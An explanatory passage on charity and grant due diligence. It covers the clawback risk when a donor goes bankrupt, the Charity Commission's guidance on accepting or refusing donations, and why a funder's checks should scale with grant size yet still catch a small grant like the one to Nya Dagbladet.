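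The charity should also plan for having missed something. Suppose an American institute receives $120,000 up front to pay a researcher for two years. If the donor goes bankrupt after six months, the institute has spent $30,000 and still has $90,000. If the bankruptcy estate demands the full amount, the institute is $30,000 short. After 18 months it would be $90,000 short. Payment in instalments would not reduce the shortfall, because the institute would have spent just as much, and the donor might also fail to pay later instalments. It is safer to take the money early, avoid relying on unpaid pledges to hire people, and build up a reserve from other donors as the grant is spent.

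The Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) tells trustees to start from the position that they will accept a gift, and then weigh the risks of refusing or returning it. They must refuse money from an illegal source. Civil Society's *Key considerations when deciding whether to accept or refuse a donation* explains that they will probably also have to refuse a gift that would undermine the charity's independence or lead to a valid legal claim. Trustees who already hold money they suspect is criminal should not send it straight back. The Commission tells them to keep it separate, report it to the police and not contact the donor.

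Funders can scale their checks on grantees in a similar way. For a £10,000 grant to a student, it is probably enough to confirm who they are, get a reference from someone other than the person who suggested them, and ask for a short report at the end. A £1 million grant to a new organisation calls for accounts, a look at its leaders' past work, and payments that depend on progress. The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026) describes a fairly friendly version of this, with quick yes-or-no questions and AI tools that gather public information for staff to verify. The foundation says that no single problem automatically rules out a grant, and that it may respond by asking for more reports, delaying payments or offering help.

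That works well for a laboratory with messy bookkeeping, but it would not have caught the problem with Nya Dagbladet, which was its beliefs. That grant was also only $100,000, from an institute that gives away millions, so a check triggered only by large amounts could have missed it. The size of a grant is a good guide to how carefully a funder should examine the grantee's budget, but even a very small grant can link the funder's name to the wrong people. The institute's new rule is sensible because it depends on how well the institute knows the applicant and applies to grants of any size.
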